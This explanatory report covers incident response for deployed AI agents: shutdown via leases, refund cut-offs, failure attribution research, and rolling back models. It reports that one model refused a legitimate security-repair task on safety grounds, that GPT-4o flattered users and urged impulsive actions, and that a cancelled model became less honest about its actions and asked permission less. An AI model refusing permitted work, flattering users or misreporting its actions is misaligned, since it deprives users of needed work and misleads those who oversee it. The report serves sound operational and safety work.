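Helper agents need a way to stop even if nobody can reach them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an agent pass a shutdown on to its helpers, and that each helper have a time limit in case the message never arrives. A lease sets such a limit by giving an agent permission to act for a short period, after which the agent must renew it. In a test described in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), 16 agents held ten-second leases, and all paused within 7.9 seconds of the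 order. Shorter leases stop agents sooner but make a brief network fault more likely to stop healthy ones.

#### A clean stop

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely define one. None of the 40 laws and policies in Perez's survey fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. For the retailer, a safe state could mean that nothing waiting in a queue can run, and that staff know which refunds went through and which remain uncertain. The following order would get it there:

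1. Stop new runs from using the refund tool.
2. Withdraw permission to pay refunds from runs already under way. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, likewise revoke an old run's authority before winding it down, because its remaining work could otherwise still take effect.
3. Freeze the queues without deleting them.
4. Stop the helper agents, and wait for any leases to expire.
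5. Ask the payment company what happened to each call that was already under way. Mark any unclear result as unknown, and do not retry it.
6. Save the traces, queues and running state, then end the processes.
7. Watch the payment company's records for refunds that arrive after the stop.

If people are in danger, the team should cut off access first. Dehghantanha recommends cleanup steps that are safe to repeat, since a responder may not know whether the first attempt worked. The team also needs to test the whole sequence. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets a rule that no new tool call or model request may begin after a stop. Joshi's harness passed tests of that rule but failed the broader check that a stop takes effect everywhere.

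### An automatic cut-off for refunds

Most published advice on automatic cut-offs concerns services that break down. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives the example of cutting off a service when half its calls fail within 60 seconds or five in a row time out, then checking every 30 seconds whether it has recovered. The double refunds would not trigger these limits, because every payment succeeds on time. The recovery check would be harmful, because no duplicates can appear while refunds are on hold. The system would look healthy, and the software would lift the hold.

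The retailer needs a limit based on the refunds themselves. Suppose it normally pays 960 refunds a day, or 40 an hour, and 12 of the 960 are legitimate repeats, such as two identical shirts returned separately. The fault adds 160 repeats a day, or 6.7 an hour. The table assumes that refunds are independent and spread evenly over the day, and that the count restarts each hour.

| Hold refunds at | False stops | Average delay with a real fault | Lost by then |
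|---|---|---|---|
| 61 refunds of any kind in an hour | One every five weeks | 40 hours | $12,000 |
| 3 repeat refunds in an hour | One every three days | 25 minutes | $130 |
| 6 repeat refunds in an hour | One every eight years | 1 hour | $320 |
| 10 repeat refunds in an hour | Almost none | 5 hours | $1,550 |

A limit on all refunds barely detects this fault, because an extra 6.7 refunds an hour is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation around 40. The limit is still a useful backstop for larger faults. If a runaway loop added 500 refunds an hour, the limit would trip in about seven minutes.

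The cost of a false stop depends mainly on what the cut-off does. If it sends refunds to staff for approval, 40 refunds at four minutes each take 2.7 hours of work, which costs about $80 at $30 an hour. If it turns off the whole agent, staff must take over about 1,670 conversations an hour. At six minutes each and the same wage, that costs about $5,000 an hour.

The fault itself costs $300 an hour. Considering only money, holding refunds for approval is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault exceeds 80 ÷ 300, or about 27%. Turning off the whole agent would not be worthwhile even if the fault were certain.

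If staff take two hours to clear a false stop, each one costs $160, and a limit of six repeats is better than three or ten. Compared with six, a limit of three would save the retailer $190 per real fault but cost it about $20,000 a year in false stops. A limit of ten would avoid one false stop every eight years but lose about $1,230 more in each real fault.

Real refunds come in bursts, especially after a sale, so the retailer should first run the rule for a few weeks with alerts only. The rule may then need different limits for different times of day. The calculation would be very different if the harm were physical. For the pharmacy's chatbot, one confirmed wrong dose is enough reason to turn off all dosage answers.

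When refunds reach the limit, the software should hold refund requests in a queue, save the relevant traces and alert the engineer on duty. It should count refunds using the payment company's records, not the harness's. If the count stops arriving, the software should hold refunds until the count resumes. Only a named person should be able to lift the hold.

The first duplicate went out at 14:20 on Wednesday. The cut-off would probably have held refunds by about 15:20, after a loss of roughly $320. By 10:30 on Thursday, the retailer had lost about $6,000.

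### Microsoft's three stages

Holding refunds only buys time. Microsoft divides the work of remediation into three stages:

- **Stop the bleed, within the first hour.** The team blocks known bad inputs, adds filters or restricts access.
- **Fan out and strengthen, over the next 24 hours.** The team looks for the wider pattern and extends its measures to thousands of related items. This requires automation because staff can't review that many by hand.
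- **Fix at the source, with no fixed deadline.** The team updates classifiers, adjusts the model or changes the system, based on what the investigation found.

Microsoft keeps monitoring after each stage to confirm that the remedy holds under varied conditions.

At the retailer, the first stage is the hold on refunds. In the second, staff would search every conversation under m-58 for other actions whose results the harness dropped, since the same fault could send an email twice. In the third, they would repair the harness. The 10:30 deadline is 80 minutes after the first alert, so the retailer would miss Microsoft's one-hour goal by 20 minutes, at a cost of about $100. Microsoft bases these time scales on its own practice and gives no figures on how often teams meet them.

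### AIR: agents that repair their own incidents

A numerical limit can't detect a sensitive file in the wrong folder. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, have the agent itself look for such incidents and repair them. Each rule has three parts:

- **Trigger:** the tool whose use activates the rule, such as one that runs Python code.
- **Check:** a plain-language description of the incident, such as a sensitive file copied to an unprotected folder.
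- **Remediate:** the steps to take, such as deleting the copy and looking for others.

After each step, the agent runs the checks for the tool it has just used. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy, abandons the original task, and then writes a rule to block similar plans in future.

The researchers tested AIR in three settings with agents running on GPT-5. They wrote one set of rules themselves and had GPT-5 generate a second.

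| Setting | Detected with hand-written rules | Detected with machine-written rules | Running time on safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 542 of 567 (96%) | 85% | Not measured |
| Household tasks | 143 of 143 (100%) | 96% | 1.44 times as long |
| Web browsing | 44 of 47 (94%) | 89% | 1.40 times as long |

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, 50 in the household and 35 in the browser. When the agent had to work out its own repair instead of following a written remedy, its success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the household and from 98% to 77% in the browser. Some machine-written remedies were impossible to carry out, such as restoring a deleted file.

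These results probably overstate how well AIR would work in a live product. The researchers wrote the rules from the risk categories in the test sets, so they knew what kinds of incident to expect. In 18 of the 25 coding categories, the harm was irreversible, so there was no repair to measure. The new blocking rules cut coding incidents from 54 to 6 and then to none over three rounds, but each round used the same tasks. This shows that the blocking rules can prevent repeats, but it is much weaker evidence that they prevent new kinds of failure.

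The false-alarm result is also limited evidence. In the browser, 27 of the 35 safe tasks failed for reasons unrelated to AIR, so the agent may never have reached the steps most likely to cause a false alarm. The tests included no safe coding tasks. Even without these problems, zero false alarms in 85 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, the retailer would get about 1,400 false alarms a day, each ending a customer's task.

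AIR's first defence also comes too late for payments, because it checks for an incident after the action. The second $45 would already have been sent. The agent also judges its own work, so AIR is a poor safeguard against an attacker who has taken control of the agent.

### SecRespond: repair plans for compromised servers

AIR's agents are told which incidents to look for and how to respond. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models without that help. They broke into ten of their own cloud servers and gave 23 models a read-only copy of each disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. Only 30–40% of the attack's actions were meant to trigger alerts. The models had to report what had happened and write a repair plan. Three model graders scored the reports and plans against 280 checkpoints, and on a sample, their scores closely matched a human expert's.

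No model both found every problem and planned a complete repair for any of the ten servers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, but only across nine servers, because it refused the remaining task on safety grounds. A team that plans to rely on a model during an attack should check beforehand that the model won't refuse the work.

Every model scored higher on detection than on planning. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% on detection but 36.0% on planning. The plans often began correctly, for instance by ending a malicious process, but omitted later steps such as replacing stolen passwords or checking that the service still worked. A team that followed such a plan could believe it had removed an attacker who still had access.

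Written procedures from a professional response team raised most scores. On one server, they increased GPT-5.4's planning score from 26% to 83%. But on another, they lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 points, perhaps because the model stopped searching once it had covered the listed categories.

Models in the benchmark only wrote plans, so it does not show how well they carry out repairs. It also concerns servers after a break-in, which differ from a malfunctioning agent. Newer models may do better.

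### Which steps to automate

Together, the two studies support automating the response to a known failure with a tested remedy, but they give little support for letting a model investigate and repair an unfamiliar failure alone. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) argues that the hard part of automated repair is deciding whether an action is safe enough to take. Its method can therefore gather more evidence, call a person or do nothing instead of attempting a repair.

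| Step | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Suspend deletion, save traces, alert staff | Software, at once, because a mistake costs little |
| Hold one kind of action when a precise limit trips | Software, because staff can easily lift the hold |
| Search the records and draft a repair plan | A model with read-only access; a person checks for missing steps |
| Apply a tested remedy to a known failure | Software, if staff can reverse the remedy |
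| Revoke a shared account or turn off the whole agent | A person, unless the likely harm is grave |
| Repair an unfamiliar failure | A person, with a model's help |
| Lift a hold or restart the agent | A named person |

Permissions should enforce this division. *AOI* (2026), a system for diagnosing cloud failures, gives its investigating component read-only access and puts repairs behind a separate gate. If the retailer did the same, a model that misread the traces could produce a bad plan but could not pay, cancel or delete anything.

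## Finding the cause

Holding refunds limits the loss at the invented retailer but leaves a faulty release in place. The engineers know that release m-58 went live 20 minutes before the first duplicate, and that the harness dropped the result of an earlier refund. They don't yet know which change in the release is to blame, or whether the dropped result fully explains the second payment. They can find out in five steps:

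1. Collect failing cases, and passing cases that resemble them.
2. Compare their manifests and traces.
3. Replay the failing cases until the failure appears again.
4. Change one component at a time.
5. Remove the suspected cause and check that the failure stops, then restore it and check that the failure returns.

Passing cases show which properties shared by the failing cases are unrelated to the failure. Suppose the retailer compares 40 conversations that ended in a duplicate refund with 40 that ended in a single refund.

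| Property | Duplicate refund | Single refund |
|---|---|---|
| Returns policy, version 12 | 40 | 40 |
| Release m-58 | 40 | 24 |
| Refund result missing from a later input | 39 | 5 |

All the conversations, failing and passing, used version 12 of the policy, so the version alone doesn't explain why some failed. The missing result is the best lead, although five conversations that lacked it still ended correctly.

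According to the manifests, m-58 differs from the previous release, m-57, in three ways. The harness now drops older tool results from long conversations to save tokens. The standing instructions no longer tell the model to look up the order before each refund. The search index is new.

Replaying a single model call takes the least compute. The engineers take the input that led to the second refund, add the missing result of the first, and run the call many times. If the model no longer generates a request for a second refund, the missing result is at least part of the cause. To find out which change matters, they have to replay whole conversations.

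### Why a replay is inexact

A replay can differ from the original run because of random sampling, batching on the server and changes in outside data. The order database now lists both refunds, for example, so a replayed agent that looks up order 5518 will find payments that did not exist when the customer first asked. Engineers can't always control the sampling. Bakish and colleagues ran Opus-5 and GPT-5.6-sol at default sampling settings because they could not set their own. If the provider has retired the model version named in the manifest, engineers can test only its successor, which may behave differently.

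Debugging tools can also change the result, as they did with one of the Claude faults. Huo and colleagues advise developers to control, replay or at least log the random elements of a run, and note that current testing frameworks offer limited support for doing so.

Using recorded tool results removes one source of variation from a replay. When the replayed agent calls a tool, the harness returns the saved result instead of contacting the payment company, so the replay can't issue a real refund. This works until the agent makes a call that wasn't in the original run. Under the old instructions, the retailer's agent looks up the order before each refund, but the failing trace has no such lookup, so the harness has no saved result to return. The engineers therefore need a simulated order database that shows the order as it stood at that moment, with the first refund already recorded.

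A message log is not enough for such a replay. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, could not replay the failures in two public collections from their message logs, so they ran the tasks again and saved a checkpoint at every step, including details such as an agent's browsing history. Adding checkpoints took substantial engineering in both of the agent frameworks they used.

### How many replays a comparison needs

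Since no single replay settles the matter, the engineers compare failure rates. Suppose the failing conversations, replayed under m-58, end in a duplicate refund 30% of the time. That is lower than in production because the replays lose some of the original conditions. If removing a suspect lowers the rate to 5%, the sample-size formula used earlier for grading gives:

n = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.25² = 32.3

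Each configuration therefore needs 33 replays for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Fisher's exact test needs about 40. In 33 replays, m-58 would produce about ten duplicates and the repaired version one or two.

The 33 replays should use different conversations, each run once under every configuration. Replaying one conversation 33 times would show only what causes the failure in that conversation.

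Testing m-58 and three variants, each with one change reverted, takes 132 replays. Testing many suspected changes also raises the risk of a false alarm, just as checking many slices does. The procedure's final step guards against this if it uses fresh replays.

### When two changes cause the failure together

Suppose that reverting either the harness change or the instruction change lowers the failure rate to 5%, and that restoring it brings the rate back to 30%. Engineers who test only one of the changes would blame whichever one they tested.

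| Duplicate refunds in replay | Old instructions: look up the order first | New instructions: no lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness: keeps tool results | 5% | 5% |
| New harness: drops older tool results | 5% | 30% |

The duplicate refunds appear only when both changes are in place, because each change removed one of two protections. Either protection gives the model a record of the earlier refund: the harness keeps the result in the model's context, or the instructions require a lookup that finds the refund in the database.

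Testing the changes one at a time therefore gives different answers depending on the starting version. Reverting either change in m-58 fixes the failure, so whichever one the engineers try first looks like the whole cause. Adding either change alone to m-57 does no harm, so neither looks like a cause. If the engineers revert only the harness, the agent will depend on a single protection without anyone knowing it.

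Two faults can also hide each other. If either one alone is enough to cause the duplicate, reverting just one of them doesn't fix the failure, so neither appears to be a cause.

Engineers can check each suspect change with few replays by removing it from the failing release and, separately, adding it to the last healthy one. If removing it fixes the failure but adding it does not cause the failure, another change must be contributing, and the engineers should test pairs of changes. Testing every combination takes eight configurations, or 264 replays, for three changes, and 1,024 configurations, or about 33,800 replays, for ten.

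Repeatedly halving the list is much faster, and finds a single cause among ten changes in at most four rounds. It can miss the cause when two changes produce the failure only in combination. If the engineers split ten changes in half and add each half to m-57 separately, there is a five-in-nine chance that the two changes will be in different halves and neither test will reproduce the failure.

### Automated failure attribution

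Testing changes works when some change is a likely cause. If a run has dozens of steps and no recent release explains the failure, someone first has to find where the run went wrong. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), people marked the critical step in 170 failed runs, which took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average.

Automated failure attribution uses software to read the trace of a failed run and identify the step that made it fail. Most research on it builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs on research and web tasks. Software had assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, and people had designed the system used in the other 58. The leading models of the time identified the correct step in fewer than 15% of the runs. The prompt was part of the problem, since GPT-4o's accuracy on the 58 runs on the human-designed system rose from 6% to 24% when Ma and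 colleagues numbered the steps and added a reminder of the annotators' guidance.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive step of a failed run as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Formally, let Ω(τ) be 1 if run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let R(τ, t) be τ redone from step t with a perfect action in place of the original one. When Ω(τ) = 0, the decisive step is the smallest t for which Ω(R(τ, t)) = 1.

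The step that caused a failure is hard to find because its consequences often look worse than it does. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and then makes several failed attempts to recover. A method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of those attempts as the cause. At the retailer, it would probably pick the second payment instead of the incomplete input that led to it.

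#### Injecting faults and re-running corrected steps

AgenTracer trains a small model on runs whose decisive step is already labelled. Two procedures produced more than 2,000 of these runs. In the first, the researchers corrupt one step of a successful run and rerun the steps after it. If the run now fails, they label the corrupted step as decisive. In the second, a model given the correct solution goes through a failed run from the start and proposes a small correction at each step. The researchers label the first step whose correction makes the run succeed.

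The second procedure can mislabel runs by chance because the published algorithm tests each correction with only one re-run. If a run would succeed on one retry in five without any correction, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the first five useless corrections will appear to work.

DoVer applies a similar test to a diagnosis. A model names a suspected step and rewrites the plan or instruction given there, and the system resumes from that point three times. Between 18% and 28% of the re-runs succeeded on web and research tasks, and 49% did on maths problems. Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If a useless edit had the same one-in-five chance of lucky success on each run, about one in ten would pass. The main results don't include re-runs without an edit, so it is hard to say how much of the success was luck.

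On the three sets of web and research tasks, between 29% and 67% of these tests were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the new instruction. Sometimes the agent lacked an ability it needed. One web-browsing agent, for example, could not jump to the bottom of a page or process PDFs. After the researchers fixed both problems, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

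#### Checking each step against rules

AgentRx uses a model to write checks from the tools' formats, any written policy and the run so far. Each check has a condition for when it applies and a statement that must then be true. For example, if an agent reports that 11 T-shirt options are available, a check recounts them in the tool's response. A second model reads the trace and the list of violated checks, and picks the first failure that the run did not recover from.

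AgentRx identified the correct step in 43% of runs on retail customer-service tasks, the test most similar to the retailer's agent, compared with 30% for the same model without the checks. It reached 83% on a system that diagnoses cloud incidents, but half of those runs had three steps or fewer. Its best result on web and file tasks, where the median run had 33 steps, was 36%. The cheaper version of the method cost 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the model alone.

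A failed check may reveal only a symptom. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded, but AgentRx identified a safety block at step 51, long after that error, as the cause. Similarly, the retailer's rule about equal refunds would flag the second payment, but a check that every completed tool result appears in the next model input would trace the failure to the harness.

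#### Learning from unlabelled runs

Two methods from 2026 avoid most of the labelling. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu et al., 2026) trains a small network on about 80 successful runs. An open model converts each step into a list of numbers, and the network learns how those numbers usually change over a successful run. It then flags the steps of a failed run that differ most from this pattern.

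When the network flagged three steps per run, at least one was faulty in 78% of runs on familiar tasks. But those runs averaged only seven steps, and an older anomaly detector did equally well. On Who&When, which the network had not trained on, its three flags included the labelled step in 45% of runs, while GPT-5's answers included it in 28%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be unusual without causing the failure, and that the step that did cause it may look normal.

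Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues train their method on failed runs without labels for which step failed, although they use some labelled runs to choose its settings. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the method learns their common patterns and gives a high score to steps that fit them poorly. To assign some of the blame to earlier steps, it then adds to each step's score γ times the weighted average score of the later steps that draw on it, where γ is between 0 and 1 and steps that draw on it more heavily get more weight.

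Suppose the retailer's incomplete model call initially scores 3, the duplicate payment 5 and the final message 1. If each step depends only on the one before it and γ is 0.8, the model call's score becomes 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 and the payment's becomes 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.8, so the method now ranks the incomplete call first.

Bakish and colleagues use another method to trace a failure back to the step that caused it. One model builds a graph of what each step inherited from earlier ones. A second model follows the graph's links back from the failure, and attributes the failure to an earlier step only if the original log confirms the link.

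| Share of Who&When runs with the correct step named | Agent teams assembled by software | System designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, AgenTracer | 37% | 21% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 48% | 34% |
| Bakish and colleagues | 55% | 29% |

None of these methods had access to the correct answer to the task. The comparison is approximate because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on only half of the runs, including about 29 in the second column. Small gaps mean little even between methods tested on the same runs. For example, Bakish and colleagues' 55% beat the previous record by about four runs out of 125.

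### What this accuracy is worth to an engineer

A tool that is often wrong can still save time if the engineer can recognise its mistakes quickly. Suppose finding the faulty step by hand takes 22 minutes and checking a suggestion takes three. At 55% accuracy, the average time falls to 3 + 0.45 × 22, or about 13 minutes. At 29% accuracy, it is nearly 19 minutes. The tool breaks even at about 14% accuracy. These savings disappear if the engineer accepts a wrong suggestion and repairs the wrong component.

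A tool that picks a step near the correct one also narrows the search. Bakish and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labelled step in 84% of the runs with software-assembled teams, leaving at most seven steps to read in those runs. Running the tool on many traces of the same failure helps if its mistakes are scattered, because the correct step will then come up most often, but not if it picks the same symptom every time, as the models in Zhu and Pu's test usually did.

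Re-running suspected steps makes a model only slightly more accurate at finding the cause of a failure. When Chen and colleagues, who built TraceElephant, let a model check its diagnoses this way, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6% when the model wasn't given the correct answer, and from 30.3% to 33.3% when it was.

A more basic limit of Who&When is that its answers name a step and an agent, while the engineer needs to know what to change. At the retailer, the correct step would be the model call that requested the second refund, but the faults are in the harness and the instructions. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowFixer, a tool that comes closer to meeting this need. FlowFixer checks each part of a workflow for missing data, wrong order and inconsistent content. It then links the failure to a cause,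 such as a poor prompt or a faulty dependency, and proposes a repair. It repaired 71.3% of the failures collected from three popular workflow platforms.

### Whether there is one decisive step

Two errors in a single run can raise the same problem as the two changes in m-58. If the run fails only because both steps went wrong, correcting either one makes it succeed, and under AgenTracer's definition the earlier one is the decisive step by convention. If either error alone would make the run fail, correcting one step is not enough unless the later step also turns out differently, so the run may have no decisive step under that definition. Yeh and colleagues therefore label every step whose uncorrected error contributed to the failure, even if correcting that step alone would not have prevented it.

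Researchers also disagree about how to assign blame when a system misses a chance to recover. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second, fact-checking agent lets it through. Chen and colleagues blame the second agent because the run could still have been saved until then. Under AgenTracer's definition, the invented fact is decisive. The retailer would face the same question if its refund tool had a duplicate check that failed.

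How often people agree about a failure depends on what researchers ask them. Barke and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect, among three annotators who labelled 30 runs with a shared list of failure categories. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts could flag as many steps as they liked in 289 runs, with no guidance on the right strategy. Of the steps that anyone flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8% and only one flagged 56.1%. Some of this disagreement reflects the open instructions, but engineers investigating a real incident also have no agreed answer to follow.

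The Who&When labels have the same weakness. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of them and considered 14 uncertain. In nine of the 14 cases, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers could find no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so low scores on this benchmark partly reflect doubtful labels.

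An engineer will therefore learn more from a ranked list of suspected steps than from a single answer. In and colleagues recommend asking several models from different families and ranking the steps by how many models flag each one. In their tests, these mixed groups matched the experts' rankings better than any single model asked three times.

### Why a model's explanation is only a lead

Asking the agent what happened is many people's first instinct, but the answer may not reveal the cause. The retailer's agent might apologize and say it should have checked for an earlier refund, but the model may only be agreeing with the accusation in the question. Like the agent's summaries, the reply also can't reveal what the harness left out.

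Tests of self-criticism show that it is a poor guide to what needs fixing. Ma and colleagues had a model read the full log of each of 26 failed runs, criticise the final answer and write a new one. In a second version, they gave the criticism to the agents for another round of work. Neither version rescued any of the runs, whereas edits at suspected steps rescued 17.6% of attempts on the same set of tasks. In a similar test by Zhang and colleagues, feeding GPT-4.1's criticism back to one agent system lowered its accuracy by about five points. These results don't prove that the criticisms were wrong, because a correct criticism can still fail to produce a repair.

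Explanations can also be convincing when the diagnosis is unstable. GPT-5.1 often flagged different steps when In and colleagues asked it to diagnose the same runs several times. A model grader still scored its reasoning about 8 out of 10 on average for quality and agreement with the experts. One of DoVer's diagnoses blamed a browsing agent for failing to find a file that the agent had already opened. The agent opened the file again when told to, but the run still failed.

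An explanation becomes useful once engineers turn it into a prediction. If the agent issued a refund twice because it did not check for an earlier one, telling it to check the conversation should stop the duplicates. In replay, that instruction would do little, because the first refund's result is missing from the conversation. Restoring that result would stop the duplicates.

### When to stop searching

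The engineers can stop looking for the cause when a more precise answer would not change what they do. At the retailer, keeping tool results, restoring the lookup and making the refund tool reject duplicates would each take little work and prevent most of the double payments. The engineers can make all three changes without settling which fault was the real cause. Staff approval of refunds costs about $80 an hour, or roughly $1,900 a day, so the engineers have good reason not to wait for a complete explanation.

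Some causes are impractical to confirm. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,700 replays per configuration, according to the sample-size formula. If the model version is gone or nobody saved the state of the run, the team may be unable to confirm the cause however many replays it runs. In such cases, the team should limit the search, for example to two more working days, and address every contributing factor that it can change with reasonable effort.

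The search should continue if an attacker may be involved, if another failure could injure someone, or if the repair fixes only part of the problem. For example, if duplicates in replay fall from 30% to 15% instead of the expected 5%, the engineers have found one cause but at least one more remains.

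## Restoring good behaviour: rolling back models, prompts and settings

The hypothetical retailer's engineers know how to fix release m-58, but need about three days to build and test the fix. Until then, they can roll back to m-57, the last release that worked.

### Why the whole release should go back

A release combines a model, a prompt, settings, tools, a search index and a harness. If each part has an old and a new version, there are 64 possible combinations, and only two have been used with customers. An engineer who reverts only one part puts one of the other 62 into production. At the retailer, reverting only the harness would leave the agent with one protection instead of the two m-57 had.

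Some mismatches cause obvious errors. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings that its API rejects from the 21 October 2026 version onwards. If a team restores an old harness that sets a temperature but keeps the new API version, every call returns an error.

Other mismatches produce no error. Many search indexes store each document as a list of numbers computed by an embedding model, and the same model has to convert each query. If a team restores an old index but keeps a newer embedding model, the search may return irrelevant documents.

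Changing the model can require changes to parameters, stored state or the loop that runs the tools, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol*. A team that rolls back to the old model has to reverse those changes too. AWS warns that teams often build recovery measures for each component and never test them together.

The retailer should save the prompt text, code and index of m-57 as well as their version numbers, because a team can restore only what it has kept. OpenAI used to store prompts for developers but set 30 November 2026 as the service's shutdown date. A manifest that holds only such a prompt's identifier is now useless for a rollback.

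### What a rollback leaves in place

A provider's prompt cache saves the computation for the opening of a prompt and reuses it only when another prompt opens with the same text. It is mostly harmless after a rollback, though refilling it costs money. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write to the cache for GPT-5.6. A cache of finished answers is more dangerous, because it can keep serving m-58's replies after the retailer has rolled m-58 back. If each saved answer carries its manifest identifier, the retailer can delete the ones m-58 produced.

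Conversations that are open during the rollback also continue afterwards with m-58's messages in them, and some models reuse their own reasoning from earlier turns. If m-58's harness deleted refund results from the saved conversation as well as from the model's input, m-57 won't have them either. If conversations last 15 minutes on average, about 420 are open at any moment, but only a handful would be long refund conversations, so staff can take those over.

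Refund requests that m-58 placed in the approval queue need the same care because some are duplicates. The customer notes also remain after the rollback and need to be cleaned separately. In ChatGPT, this persistence is deliberate, and earlier conversations and background that users have shared can carry over to newer models, according to OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*.

### Reverting, patching forward or filtering

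| Method | Conditions that favour it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Revert to the previous release | The failure began with a recent release, and the previous one can still run | Losing newer features and security repairs |
| Patch forward with a new release | The old release is unavailable or has a worse fault; the cause is clear and the change small | A hurried change that brings its own fault |
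| Add a temporary filter | Harm is continuing, and a simple rule recognises it | Hiding the cause; missing other forms of the failure |

The retailer should revert first. Having staff approve refunds would cost $80 if m-57 is restored within an hour, but about $5,800 over the three days engineers would need to finish a patch. Reverting first might be the wrong choice if m-58 had started saving customer notes in a format that m-57 can't read, or had fixed a security hole. Reverting also doesn't help when only the provider has changed something.

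A filter needs an owner and an end date. Before removing a filter, the team should replay the failing cases with it turned off, because it can hide a fault that nobody has repaired. In 2025, Anthropic engineers removed a workaround and exposed a deeper bug.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI applied a quick patch and then rolled the update back completely. The updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week.

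OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that may have combined to cause it, much as two changes did in m-58. They included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that steer training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

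Before the launch, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI put the favourable results ahead of the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

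OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, according to OpenAI. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems, so some users had the update for about five days. A deployer with far fewer servers will probably be faster, but it should time a rehearsal before promising to restore a previous version within an hour.

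OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, and its 2026 release notes included a change to the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a new pre-release check in which the company took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model generate a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled the results for policy violations and deception. OpenAI says that such tests can't faithfully recreate every production setting, but that in earlier research they could predict whether a problem would become far more common.

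In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had become less honest about its actions and worse at asking for permission. The decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promise, though one cancelled release can't show how consistently OpenAI keeps it.

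### When the provider controls the model

The retailer can restore its own prompt and harness at any time, but it can return to an earlier model only while the provider still serves it. The first precaution is to pin the model, which means requesting one exact version rather than an alias, a name that the provider can point at a different model. For example, Google Cloud offers aliases that always lead to the latest stable Gemini model.

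Pinning a model version is reliable only if the provider keeps that version unchanged. Microsoft fixes the weights of a model once it is generally available on Foundry, its platform for hosted models, and says that later security patches don't affect the outputs. But OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing the model's name. Services that choose a model for each request are even less predictable. When Microsoft replaced some of the models behind its router, customers on the default setting received the new selection without redeploying, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026), but customers who had chosen their own subset of models did not.

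Pinned versions also expire. These were the providers' terms in late 2026:

| Provider | Minimum notice | At retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for general models, three for specialised ones, perhaps two weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for public models | Requests fail; some cloud platforms set their own dates |
| Microsoft | 60 days for general models, 30 for previews | Standard deployments switch to a replacement unless the customer has opted out |

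OpenAI and Microsoft can both retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its API three months later, and a developer on OpenAI's forum complained that this was less than the required notice. Providers sometimes reverse a withdrawal, but deployers can't plan on it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT around the release of GPT-5, restored it after users objected, and retired it there in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

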